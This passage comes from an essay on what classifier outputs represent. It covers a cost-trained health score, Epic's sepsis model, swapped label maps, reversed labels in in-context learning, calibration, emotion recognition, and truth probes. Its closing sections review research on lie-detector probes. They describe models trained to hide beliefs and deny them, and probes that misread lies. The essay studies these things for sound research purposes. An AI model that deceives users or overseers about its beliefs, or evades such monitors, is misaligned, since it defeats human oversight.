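| 3 | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

A white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. If the engineers replace the cost annotations with each patient's number of conditions and retrain the network, both patients qualify with four.

Every original annotation accurately recorded what the hospital had spent. The theories disagree about whether the score of 6,400 for a Black patient with four conditions correctly represents his costs or wrongly represents him as needing less care than a white patient with the same conditions.

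| Position | The score represents | Is it true? | Where the mistake lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational theories | cost | yes | display label |
| Dretske's later theory; Shea | cost | yes | display label |
| Millikan, if the programme exists to help sick people | need | no | network's output |
| Shared-property rule | cost | yes | display label |
| Intended-property rule, accountants' intentions | cost | yes | display label |
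| Intended-property rule, engineers' intentions | need | no | choice of annotation |
| Alfred | nothing | neither true nor false | display label and those who believe it |

According to the informational theories, the score represents cost, because it matches cost perfectly but matches need only roughly. Dretske's later theory and Shea's theory also imply that it represents cost, because training rewarded the network for matching bills.

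Neander's theory, which ties content to what a system responds to, doesn't fit easily into the table, because a network can't respond to a bill that doesn't exist yet. On her theory, the score could represent something that has already affected the records, such as the patient's illnesses or the hospital's habit of spending less on him, but not next year's cost. Her theory has this difficulty with any classifier that predicts future events, although she proposed it only for perception.

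Millikan's answer depends on why the hospital keeps the programme. If the hospital keeps it because the extra care helps sick people, the programme succeeds only if the score corresponds to need. But a hospital may keep such a programme because early treatment prevents expensive emergencies. The score then has to correspond to avoidable future costs, which differ from both total costs and need.

The intended-property rule gives two answers because no single person has Pat's role. The accountants who recorded the bills meant only to record spending. The engineers who chose those bills as annotations meant them to indicate need. In the earlier case of the wrong folder, where a team trained a pneumonia detector on films coded for broken ribs, it seemed right to go by what the coders intended rather than what the team planned. By the same reasoning, the score represents cost. But the cases differ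 somewhat, because that team didn't know what its films were coded for, whereas these engineers chose the cost figures deliberately.

Alfred can say that the score indicates spending very well but need poorly. If someone says the score misrepresents need, he would take that as a claim about the people who relied on it.

On most of these views, renaming the score "expected cost" would make the screen accurate, but the Black patient with four conditions would still miss the extra care. To prevent that, the hospital would have to change the annotations or its rule for admitting patients, and it can see this without deciding what the score represents.

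### A sepsis score trained on treatment

The annotations behind a widely used sepsis score are harder to classify than bills, which openly record something other than illness. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often can't be sure that a patient has it until later. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, sells a program that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Its first version used logistic regression rather than a neural network, but logistic regression works much like a single unit of a network. The developers fitted the weights to annotated cases, so the same question arises about what the program's output represents.

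The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the tool's developers counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and took it to have begun when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who evaluated the tool, pointed out that this trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the moment they recognised it. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and the developers would have counted those patients as healthy.

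Singh and his colleagues tested the score on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, using a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the score missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. But Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two groups had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

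*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same university, used 77,582 hospital stays to measure how much the score depended on what doctors had already done. The AUC was 0.87 when the study included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when the study included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when it also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for sepsis or treating it. Antibiotic orders were among the program's inputs, so it could match its annotations partly by detecting that a doctor had already acted.

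Epic's AUC fell partly because hospitals have less data about a patient early in his stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simpler program that used no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. This supports their view that Epic's score relied on doctors' judgement, although it doesn't show that the score relied on nothing else.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors' first relevant orders, so the new version does more than repeat what doctors have already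 decided. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The results also depend on how researchers count scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 based on every score separately. A doctor looking at the screen at a given moment sees one of those separate scores.

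Wong and colleagues' own standard for sepsis also depends on treatment. They counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so they could not count untreated sepsis. An alert might also lead a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later count as evidence that the alert was right. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals already receiving alerts from an older version introduced the new one.

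Under the informational theories, the first version's score seems to represent doctors' suspicion of sepsis more than sepsis itself. The shared-property rule gives a similar result, because the positive cases shared a bill for sepsis and a clinician's response. Under either approach, the score could be accurate even though the word "sepsis" on the screen was misleading.

The intended-property rule distinguishes this score from the one based on costs. A billing code for sepsis means that the patient had sepsis, even if the person who entered it mainly wanted the hospital to get paid, whereas an entry of $8,000 doesn't mean that anyone is ill. Under this rule, the score represents sepsis and was false of many patients whose sepsis it missed. But the developers themselves supplied the meaning of the onset time. A nurse who recorded an order for antibiotics at three o'clock did not mean that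 sepsis began then. The developers took the entry to mean that, just as the engineers took the hospital's bills to mean illness.

Even if billing staff meant "sepsis", they may not all have meant the same condition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one locally trained program on 198,494 patient visits using three common definitions of sepsis, and its performance varied substantially with the definition. The same score for the same patient can therefore be wrong under one definition and right under another, even though the word on the screen is the same.

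## Changed display labels and changed uses

Suppose an engineer updates the X-ray program's screens and accidentally swaps two lines of the label map. Position 1 now has the display label "clear", and position 0 has "pneumonia". The weights haven't changed, so a film with a marker still gets 0.8 in position 1, but the doctor now reads "clear: 80%". Over the next few weeks, the doctors notice that most patients with "clear" films are ill. Nobody reports the fault, and the doctors learn to read the screen in reverse.

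### A swapped label map

We can count the effects for another 1,000 patients like the original ones, 500 each from hospitals A and B. Here, "clear" is true of a patient if he doesn't have pneumonia.

| | Before the swap | First day after it | After doctors have adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, marked film | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Word on the screen, marked film | "pneumonia" | "clear" | "clear" |
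| Doctor's conclusion, marked film | pneumonia | no pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Patients of whom the word is true | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Patients about whom the doctor is right | 800 | 200 | 800 |

The mutual information between the disease and the screen is still 0.28 bits in all three columns. Swapping the two words swaps the earlier percentages, so 80% of patients with "clear" films have pneumonia, compared with 20% of those with "pneumonia" films. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities, so no one-to-one renaming of the outputs can change it.

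The doctors' conclusions do lose information for a while. If a proportion *q* of the doctors have learned to read the screen in reverse, the conclusions are right in 0.2 + 0.6*q* of cases. When *q* is 0.5, half of the conclusions are right, and someone who saw them without knowing which doctor reached each one would learn nothing about the patients.

If training history fixes content, as on Cappelen and Dever's account, a high output still represents pneumonia after the swap, and the network is wrong about the same 200 patients in every column. If current use fixes content, an output represents whatever its present readers take it to show. On the first day, a high output then represents the absence of pneumonia, and the network is wrong about 800 patients. Later, when half the doctors read the screen one way and half the other, the output has either two contents or none. After a few weeks,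 a high output represents pneumonia again, and the network is wrong about 200 patients.

It seems odd that the network should become so much worse overnight when it responds to every film as it did before. A defender of current use could avoid this result by counting only uses that do some good. The doctors' first-day use of "clear" mostly fails, so it need not give the output a new content. A treatment queue that reads the number in position 1, not the words, would also keep moving the right patients forward. The doctors might even discover the fault when they found patients with "clear" films at the front of the queue.

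What the word on the screen means is a separate question. A doctor who has adjusted to the display might tell a new colleague that "clear" means pneumonia in this hospital, which gives the word a new local meaning. Or she might say that the screen is usually wrong, so it is best to assume the opposite. In that case "clear" keeps its English meaning and is usually false. The new colleague would make the same treatment decisions after hearing either explanation.

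Suppose the manufacturer then finds the mistake and restores the original words without telling anyone. Doctors who still read the screen in reverse will be wrong about 800 of the next 1,000 patients. Whatever the output represents, the manufacturer needs to know how people read the screen before changing it.

### Dennett's coin detector

A device's use can also change while its display stays the same. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q. Some metal slugs do too, and we call those cases mistakes. According to Dennett, the machine counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, only because of the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users.

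Somebody then moves the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 match US quarters in size, weight and metal because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine enters the same physical state as before when it accepts one, but a US quarter now counts as a slug. If customers insert 95 quarter-balboas and 5 US quarters, the machine makes 95 mistakes by the old standard and 5 by the new one.

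According to Dennett, when the standard changes depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it would accept quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until someone notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. Taking the machine apart wouldn't show which case applies, since it could be identical to one built for Panama. Dennett concludes that there is no deeper fact about what the state means than what people chose the machine for and how they use it.

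Dennett then applies the same reasoning to people. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry their capsule out of danger and find energy. The robot would have to make its own plans, and might even bargain with other robots. If its states still had only the meaning its builder gave them, Dennett argues, our own thoughts would be in the same position, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. Where two accounts of what natural selection built something for are equally well supported, he thinks there is no fact about which is correct.

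Dennett reports that Fodor had dismissed the drinks machine as irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Someone who agrees with Fodor can accept everything Dennett says about Panama but deny that it applies to people. Dretske also distinguished the functions we assign to instruments, which depend on our purposes, from natural functions, which don't. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire meaning of its own by learning, but could not have it when it was first made.

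Dretske's reply matters for classifiers because training adjusts a network's weights in response to examples, whereas engineers design a coin sensor for a coin they already have in mind. If training counts as the right kind of learning, the X-ray network's output represents the same thing wherever a hospital installs it and whatever label its screen shows. Dennett can answer that learning does no more than natural selection to settle what the output represents. The marker and the disease can both help explain why training produced these weights, so more than one account of the output's function remains well supported.

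Function theorists can also point out that Dennett's own verdict relies on history, because it depends on whether the franchise-holder chose the machine to accept quarter-balboas. If they count deliberate choice as a source of functions, they can say that the machine acquired a new function in Panama. The two sides then disagree mainly about cases where an old function conflicts with a new one.

Suppose a supervisor at hospital A installs a second copy of the X-ray program to check whether her technicians are using the marker. On both Dennett's and Egan's views, her copy makes no mistakes, while the doctors' copy still does. If training history fixes the content as pneumonia, both copies produce the same false outputs about patients, and the supervisor still learns about markers from them. This is odd but possible, just as we can tell from a man's hoarse voice that he has a cold even when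 what he says is false.

### When the output is a word

A language model produces text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word. Its last layer has a position for every item in its vocabulary, so its label map is a list of words and pieces of words. A user can use such a model as a classifier by writing a prompt with a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review to classify. In this method, called in-context learning, the examples affect the answer without changing the weights, so the user can reverse the labels in the examples and see whether the model uses the words in the new way.

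Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this with six classification tasks, usually giving 16 examples per category. They scored the answers against the original categories, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary examples and 22.5% when every example was reversed. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which suggests that the reversed examples disrupted their answers but that they did not learn the new pairing. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what a word ordinarily means.

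Later studies make the size limit look less sharp. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models did better than chance on reversed labels, but even with the longest prompts their accuracy levelled off below what they reached with ordinary labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested models with 1 to 12 billion weights. An 8-billion-weight Llama model classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when given eight ordinary examples. When given eight reversed examples, it gave the ordinary answer in 47.4% of cases and the reversed answer in the rest.

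Krishna Kumar says that these models never override a word's meaning, but his measure could not have shown otherwise, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the original category and the reversed one, which is impossible. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights improved at some reversed tasks as they received more examples. A model can improve without reversing most of its answers, so this result is compatible with his accuracy figures.

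Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how strongly the examples and the word's ordinary meaning each influence the answer. They gave Qwen3 models of four sizes twelve examples, with category names such as "animal" and "food", and then the same examples with the names exchanged. They scored each prompt by its margin, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model made the answer that fitted the examples than the other answer. With ordinary names, the examples (*E*) and the meaning of the words (*M*) favour the same answer, while with exchanged names they oppose each other:

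ordinary margin = *E* + *M*

exchanged margin = *E* − *M*

Half the sum of the two margins is therefore *E*, and half the difference is *M*.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary margin | Exchanged margin | Examples (*E*) | Word meaning (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

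In the smallest model, the influence of the examples and the influence of ordinary meaning cancel out. In the largest, the examples have the stronger influence, and the model makes the exchanged name nearly three times as probable as the ordinary one. Both influences grow with model size, but that of the examples grows faster. Gao and Gao traced the influence of the examples to particular parts of the network, which look up earlier examples of the same category and copy their labels. The influence of ordinary meaning came mostly from other parts.

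Models can also copy labels that make no sense. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time. When the examples were labelled with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

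Liu also applied one model's final read-out step to its earlier layers. In the middle of the network this gave "dog" almost every time, even with the "cat" examples, but a few layers later it gave "cat". The model uses this step only at the end, so it is only an approximate guide to earlier layers. Still, the result suggests that a network can distinguish the dogs correctly and output the wrong word.

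### Does the word keep its ordinary meaning?

When a large model is given examples with reversed labels and then answers "positive" for a bad review, its answer can be described in at least three ways. "Positive" may now mean that a review is bad. The word may keep its usual meaning, in which case the answer is false and the task is to give false answers. Or the answer may continue a pattern without being a claim about the review. All three descriptions fit the same answers, just as the doctors' two explanations of the screen did.

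The influence of ordinary meaning in Gao and Gao's figures doesn't show that the word keeps its meaning. People who agree to say "yes" for "no" in a game also slip out of habit, and this doesn't show that "yes" still means yes in the game. Likewise, *M* measures how much the word's usual associations affect which word the model outputs, not what the word means when the model outputs it.

Theories that rely on training history favour the ordinary meaning, since the model learned "positive" from text in which people used it in the usual way. Grindrod reaches a similar result on the grounds that the word belongs to an existing language. He also separates whether a model's words are meaningful from what speech acts the model performs with them. This distinction allows a compromise in which "positive" keeps its English meaning, but the person who wrote the prompt learns from it that the review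 is bad. Similarly, two spies can agree to use "the weather is fine" as a warning, and the sentence still means in English that the weather is fine.

Reversed examples are an unclear way to introduce a new meaning, because they look just like mistakes. Explicit definitions are clearer, and contracts routinely use them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in a list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The distributor doesn't have to report misuse of a similar name outside the list, even if he never read the definition. The earlier definition fixes the word's meaning, however a particular reader understands it.

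Earlier models were bad at following such definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test in which a model must, for example, give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462. Over half of the model families tested fell to chance or below at their largest size. Wu and Xiao used 1,244 questions from the same test on newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the definition, both GPT models went back to the usual meaning in about 98% of cases.

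A model that hasn't seen a local definition is like a visiting doctor who doesn't know that her colleagues take "clear" to mean pneumonia. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash about an invented trading desk and restaurant group, it got 44.2% of the questions about common words with a new local meaning wrong, compared with 14.8% for words in their usual sense. It often repeated the same wrong answer when they asked again. Adding the definitions raised its accuracy on the whole set from 70% to 97%.

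Definitions and later use can also conflict within a single prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Over 870 pairs of words, the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. But when a sentence that used "mouse" for the animal came between the instruction and the sentence to complete, the model again gave "mouse" the higher probability.

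The model responded more to the latest use of the word than to the definition. Whether that was right depends on whether the writer of the prompt had dropped the new definition by the sentence about the mouse or had used the word there by mistake.

### Retraining on users' corrections

In the cases so far, the weights stayed the same while people used the outputs differently. But many companies collect users' corrections and train the network on them, so later use becomes part of its training history.

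Suppose the X-ray program, with its swapped label map, asks doctors to enter each patient's final diagnosis by choosing one of the two words on the screen. A doctor who reads English in the usual way chooses "pneumonia" for a sick patient. The software looks up the word in the label map and stores the annotation 0. When the engineers retrain the network, a sick patient's marked film has *y* = 0 and *p* = 0.8 in the earlier formula for a weight update. The weight from the marker to position 1 changes by

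0.1 × 1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.08

and drops from about 1.39 to 1.31. Four in five marked films now have the annotation 0, so the weight goes on falling until position 1 reaches 0.2 for marked films. The screen then shows "pneumonia: 80%" for them, as it did before the swap. If the values for unmarked films rise at the same pace, there is a point on the way where every film gets 0.5. The output then carries no information about the disease, so retraining, unlike the swap itself, can change the mutual information.

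Doctors who have learned to read the screen in reverse might also use the words in reverse when they annotate, and choose "clear" for a sick patient. The software would store 1, as in the original training data, and retraining would barely change the weight. If half the doctors used the words in reverse and half used them normally, the annotations would cancel out, and the network would lose what it had learned.

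Corrections can also mislead when the label map is correct. Suppose the program asks doctors to enter a diagnosis only when the screen is wrong. The corrected films would then come from the 100 healthy patients at hospital A and the 100 sick patients at hospital B, and every corrected film with a marker would belong to a healthy patient. A network trained only on these 200 films that still relied on the marker would learn to treat it as a sign of health, and would be wrong about the other 800.

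A company can add corrections to a language model's prompt as examples or use them to retrain the model's weights. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 23 difficult tasks. With 30 examples, a 9-billion-weight Gemma model averaged 57.1% with prompting and 52.8% with retraining. With about 150 examples for most tasks, prompting reached 56.6% and retraining 69.7%. Examples in a prompt stop having an effect once someone deletes them, but the effects of retraining remain because the weights have changed.

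Retraining can change how a model responds to later examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training models further on tasks whose answers were arbitrary symbols. These models then followed reversed labels much better than models trained only to follow instructions, although the extra training included no reversed labels.

Once the X-ray network has learned from doctors who read the words in the usual way, theories based on training history and theories based on current use can both imply that a high value in position 1 represents the absence of pneumonia. They may still differ on when this became true. A single update hardly changes the output, and it would be strange if one doctor's entry outweighed the 1,000 original annotations. Perhaps the content changes when the new annotations explain the network's behaviour better than the old ones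 do, roughly when the weight from the marker falls below zero. Cappelen and Dever would need a similar rule to decide between two conflicting sets of coded cases.

The new content may not match the labels on every copy of the program. Suppose the manufacturer sends the retrained weights to a fourth hospital, which also puts markers on the films of its sicker patients but never received the faulty label map. Its screens still pair position 1 with "pneumonia". They will now show "no pneumonia: 80%" for most patients who have pneumonia, because the label map at other hospitals had a mistake in two lines.

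## Outputs read as saying more than they do

A screen can mislead even when the label map is correct. Suppose engineers retrain the X-ray network on films without markers, so that it responds to patches in the lungs. It gives one film a softmax value of 0.97 in position 1, and the screen shows "pneumonia: 97% certain". The network is working as trained, and "pneumonia" is the right word for position 1, but a doctor may learn less from the number than she thinks. The same can happen when a program reports "anger" in a face or "deception" in a chatbot's reply.

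### "97% certain"

Training adjusted the network's values to lower the loss on annotated films. The display label invites a stronger reading, on which the program is right about 97 of every 100 films with this score. A classifier is calibrated if that reading holds for every value *p* it gives:

*P*(correct | value is *p*) = *p*

Suppose a hospital collects 100 films with a value of 0.97 and later finds that 85 of the patients have pneumonia. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap of 12 percentage points, because a calibrated program would get 97 right on average and rarely fewer than 93. Engineers often average such gaps over all the values, weighted by the number of cases, and call the result the expected calibration error. If another 100 films have a value of 0.60 and 58 of those patients have pneumonia, the error over the two groups is (12 + 2) / 2 = 7 percentage points.

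Training can produce this overconfidence. A large network may classify nearly all its training films correctly, and training then keeps raising the values because this lowers the loss. Raising the value for one film from 0.85 to 0.97, for example, lowers its loss from 0.16 to 0.03. On the 100 new films, however, the average loss is 0.55, and it would have been 0.42 if the network had given every film 0.85.

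In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of the time were often overconfident, while a small network of 1990s design was fairly well calibrated. They reduced one 110-layer network's expected calibration error from about 16.5 percentage points to about 1.3 by dividing all its scores by a constant before applying softmax. In the X-ray example, a value of 0.97 means the two scores differ by ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.48. Halving the scores reduces the difference to 1.74, and softmax then gives 0.85. The higher score stays higher, so the program still chooses the same category for every film.

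In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that several newer image classifier designs were well calibrated without any correction, although calibration still tended to get worse on images unlike the training images. Calibration also depends on the population. The original X-ray network's "pneumonia: 80%" is perfectly calibrated at hospital A, but its "no pneumonia: 80%" is off by 30 points at hospital C. Even a perfectly calibrated program may not be useful. A program that gave every patient at hospital C a value of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help doctors tell which patients had pneumonia.

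A language model can express confidence through the softmax value of its answer or through a number it writes, as in "I am 95% sure". OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's softmax values on a multiple-choice exam were close to calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after further training with human feedback. Written confidence has often been less well calibrated. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test published in 2025, asks models difficult academic questions and has them state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o answered about 3% correctly, with a calibration error of about 90 points. GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered about 25% correctly, with an error of about 50. The test includes only questions that earlier models got wrong, so GPT-4o's figures exaggerate its overconfidence on ordinary questions.

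In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues suggested one reason why models guess confidently instead of admitting ignorance. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who train models to do well on such tests reward confident guessing.

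### A face annotated "anger"

In 2016, Emad Barsoum and colleagues asked ten people to choose an emotion word for each of about 35,000 photographs of faces. They then trained networks on these votes, in one version on the share that each word received. If eight people choose "anger" for a face and two choose "disgust", the loss is

−0.8 ln *p*(anger) − 0.2 ln *p*(disgust)

which is lowest when the network gives "anger" 0.8 and "disgust" 0.2. A screen that shows "anger: 80%" for this face appears to describe what the person feels. Training optimised a prediction of what observers would call the face, and nobody asked the people in the photographs how they felt. As with the health score trained on costs, the annotations can be accurate records of something other than what the display label names.

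Observers also disagree with each other. For AffectNet, a larger collection of faces published in 2017, two annotators named the emotion in the same 36,000 images and agreed on about 61% of them. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the people in the pictures felt the emotions the observers named.

In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether people reliably make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, whether the face is specific to that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies a great deal, and a scowl often expresses something else, such as concentration.

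How often the displayed label is correct depends on specificity as well as reliability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a student is angry 10% of the time, and that she scowls during 30% of her angry moments and 10% of the others. She is then angry and scowling 3% of the time, and scowling without being angry 9% of the time. A program that detected scowls perfectly and displayed "anger" for each one would be right about her feelings for a quarter of her scowls.

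Later studies have produced evidence for both sides. In 2021, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined the results of earlier experiments and found that the expressions predicted for basic emotions accompanied those emotions in only a minority of cases. In the same year, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This supports the idea that faces carry information about the situation, but observers supplied the network's annotations, and the videos don't record what anyone felt.

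The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk and requires those who use them to inform the people exposed to them. Its preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among the systems' shortcomings, much the same problems that Barrett and her colleagues examined.

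The preamble also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Changing a program's display label from "angry" to "scowling" may therefore take it outside the definition, even though the network is the same. But an employer can't avoid the ban this way if supervisors still use the screen to judge who is angry.

### A probe annotated "true"

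The annotations for a truth probe record whether each sentence is true. Researchers give a language model sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", record the model's internal state near the end of each one, and train the probe to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. Some hope to use such probes as lie detectors, which could show "deception: 0.9" beside a chatbot's reply. But the probe has only been trained to predict the annotations of particular sentences from the model's internal states.

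Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether these probes work on other sentences. They trained probes on the states of Meta's LLaMA 30b, using sentences about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of new statements about science. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions of such statements, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science statements and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%.

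The probes did worse than chance on negated sentences, which suggests that they had learned something that goes with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones. For example, a probe might respond to whether a city and a country belong together:

| Sentence | True? | Do the names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
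| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

Such a probe would be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found nearly this pattern in the early layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on plain sentences about cities separated true plain sentences from false ones nearly perfectly, but up to about the tenth layer they classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. The probes handled both kinds well in the middle layers. The choice of layer may therefore explain some earlier failures, though probably not Levinstein and Herrmann's, because they used late layers of an older model.

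Poulis and colleagues trained a late-layer probe on claims about how many of two cities were in a given country, but it had an AUC of only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the model's states contained information about whether those claims were true that the first probe did not detect.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that uses no annotations. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed it on the grounds that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. If a probe gives them the values *p*₁ and *p*₂, the loss is

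(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The loss is low when the probe's values for a sentence and its negation add up to 1 and lie far from 0.5. A probe that gave 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to its negation would therefore have a loss of only 0.0009, whichever sentence was true. Levinstein and Herrmann's last-layer probes came close to this, with average values of 0.968 and 0.035 and an accuracy of 55%. Hiding the word "not" from the probe more effectively wouldn't fix the deeper problem that this kind of consistency doesn't single out truth. The probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

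A probe's values also may not match the language model's own degrees of confidence, if it has any. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are good and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's opinions. The uncle doesn't act on them either, so they would fail Harding's condition that a system must use the information it represents.

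### From "true" to "deceptive"

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reported better results, with a classifier that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, ran a harder test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They told a 70-billion-weight Llama model to answer questions such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. They then gave probes from earlier studies a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]".

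All but one of the earlier probes had an AUC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The other probe reached 0.96 but completely reversed true and false answers in another test. The probes seem to have relied on whether an answer followed instructions, which normally coincides with truthfulness in models trained to be both obedient and honest.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer falsely. It had a perfect AUC on the format test, but they had designed the training data to remove this confusion. Its AUC of 0.98 on a different test, in which the model played characters such as a flat-earther, is more informative. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer Gemma model, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the format test and two related tests but had an AUC of 0.17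 on the role-playing test.

A lie detector also has to do more than detect false sentences, because on a common definition, someone lies only if she states something she believes to be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a belief or a habit. One model assumed that the user was a woman, chose feminine forms when it translated her words into French, and denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers tested three detectors that don't read a model's written reasoning, two of them probes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers. The detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models simply prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to hide something. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

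Conversely, someone can deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote an honest answer, a false answer, and a misleading but not false answer to each of 97 questions. Asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, a misleading speaker might say that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope. He trained two probes for a Llama model on sentences labeled true or false, one using single sentences and the other using the same kind of sentences placed in short dialogues.

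| | Sentence probe | Dialogue probe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers flagged | 22 of 97 | 7 of 97 |
| Misleading answers flagged | 52 of 97 | 72 of 97 |
| False answers flagged | 81 of 97 | 81 of 97 |
| Errors if the display label is "false" | 90 of 291 | 95 of 291 |
| Errors if the display label is "deceptive" | 83 of 291 | 48 of 291 |

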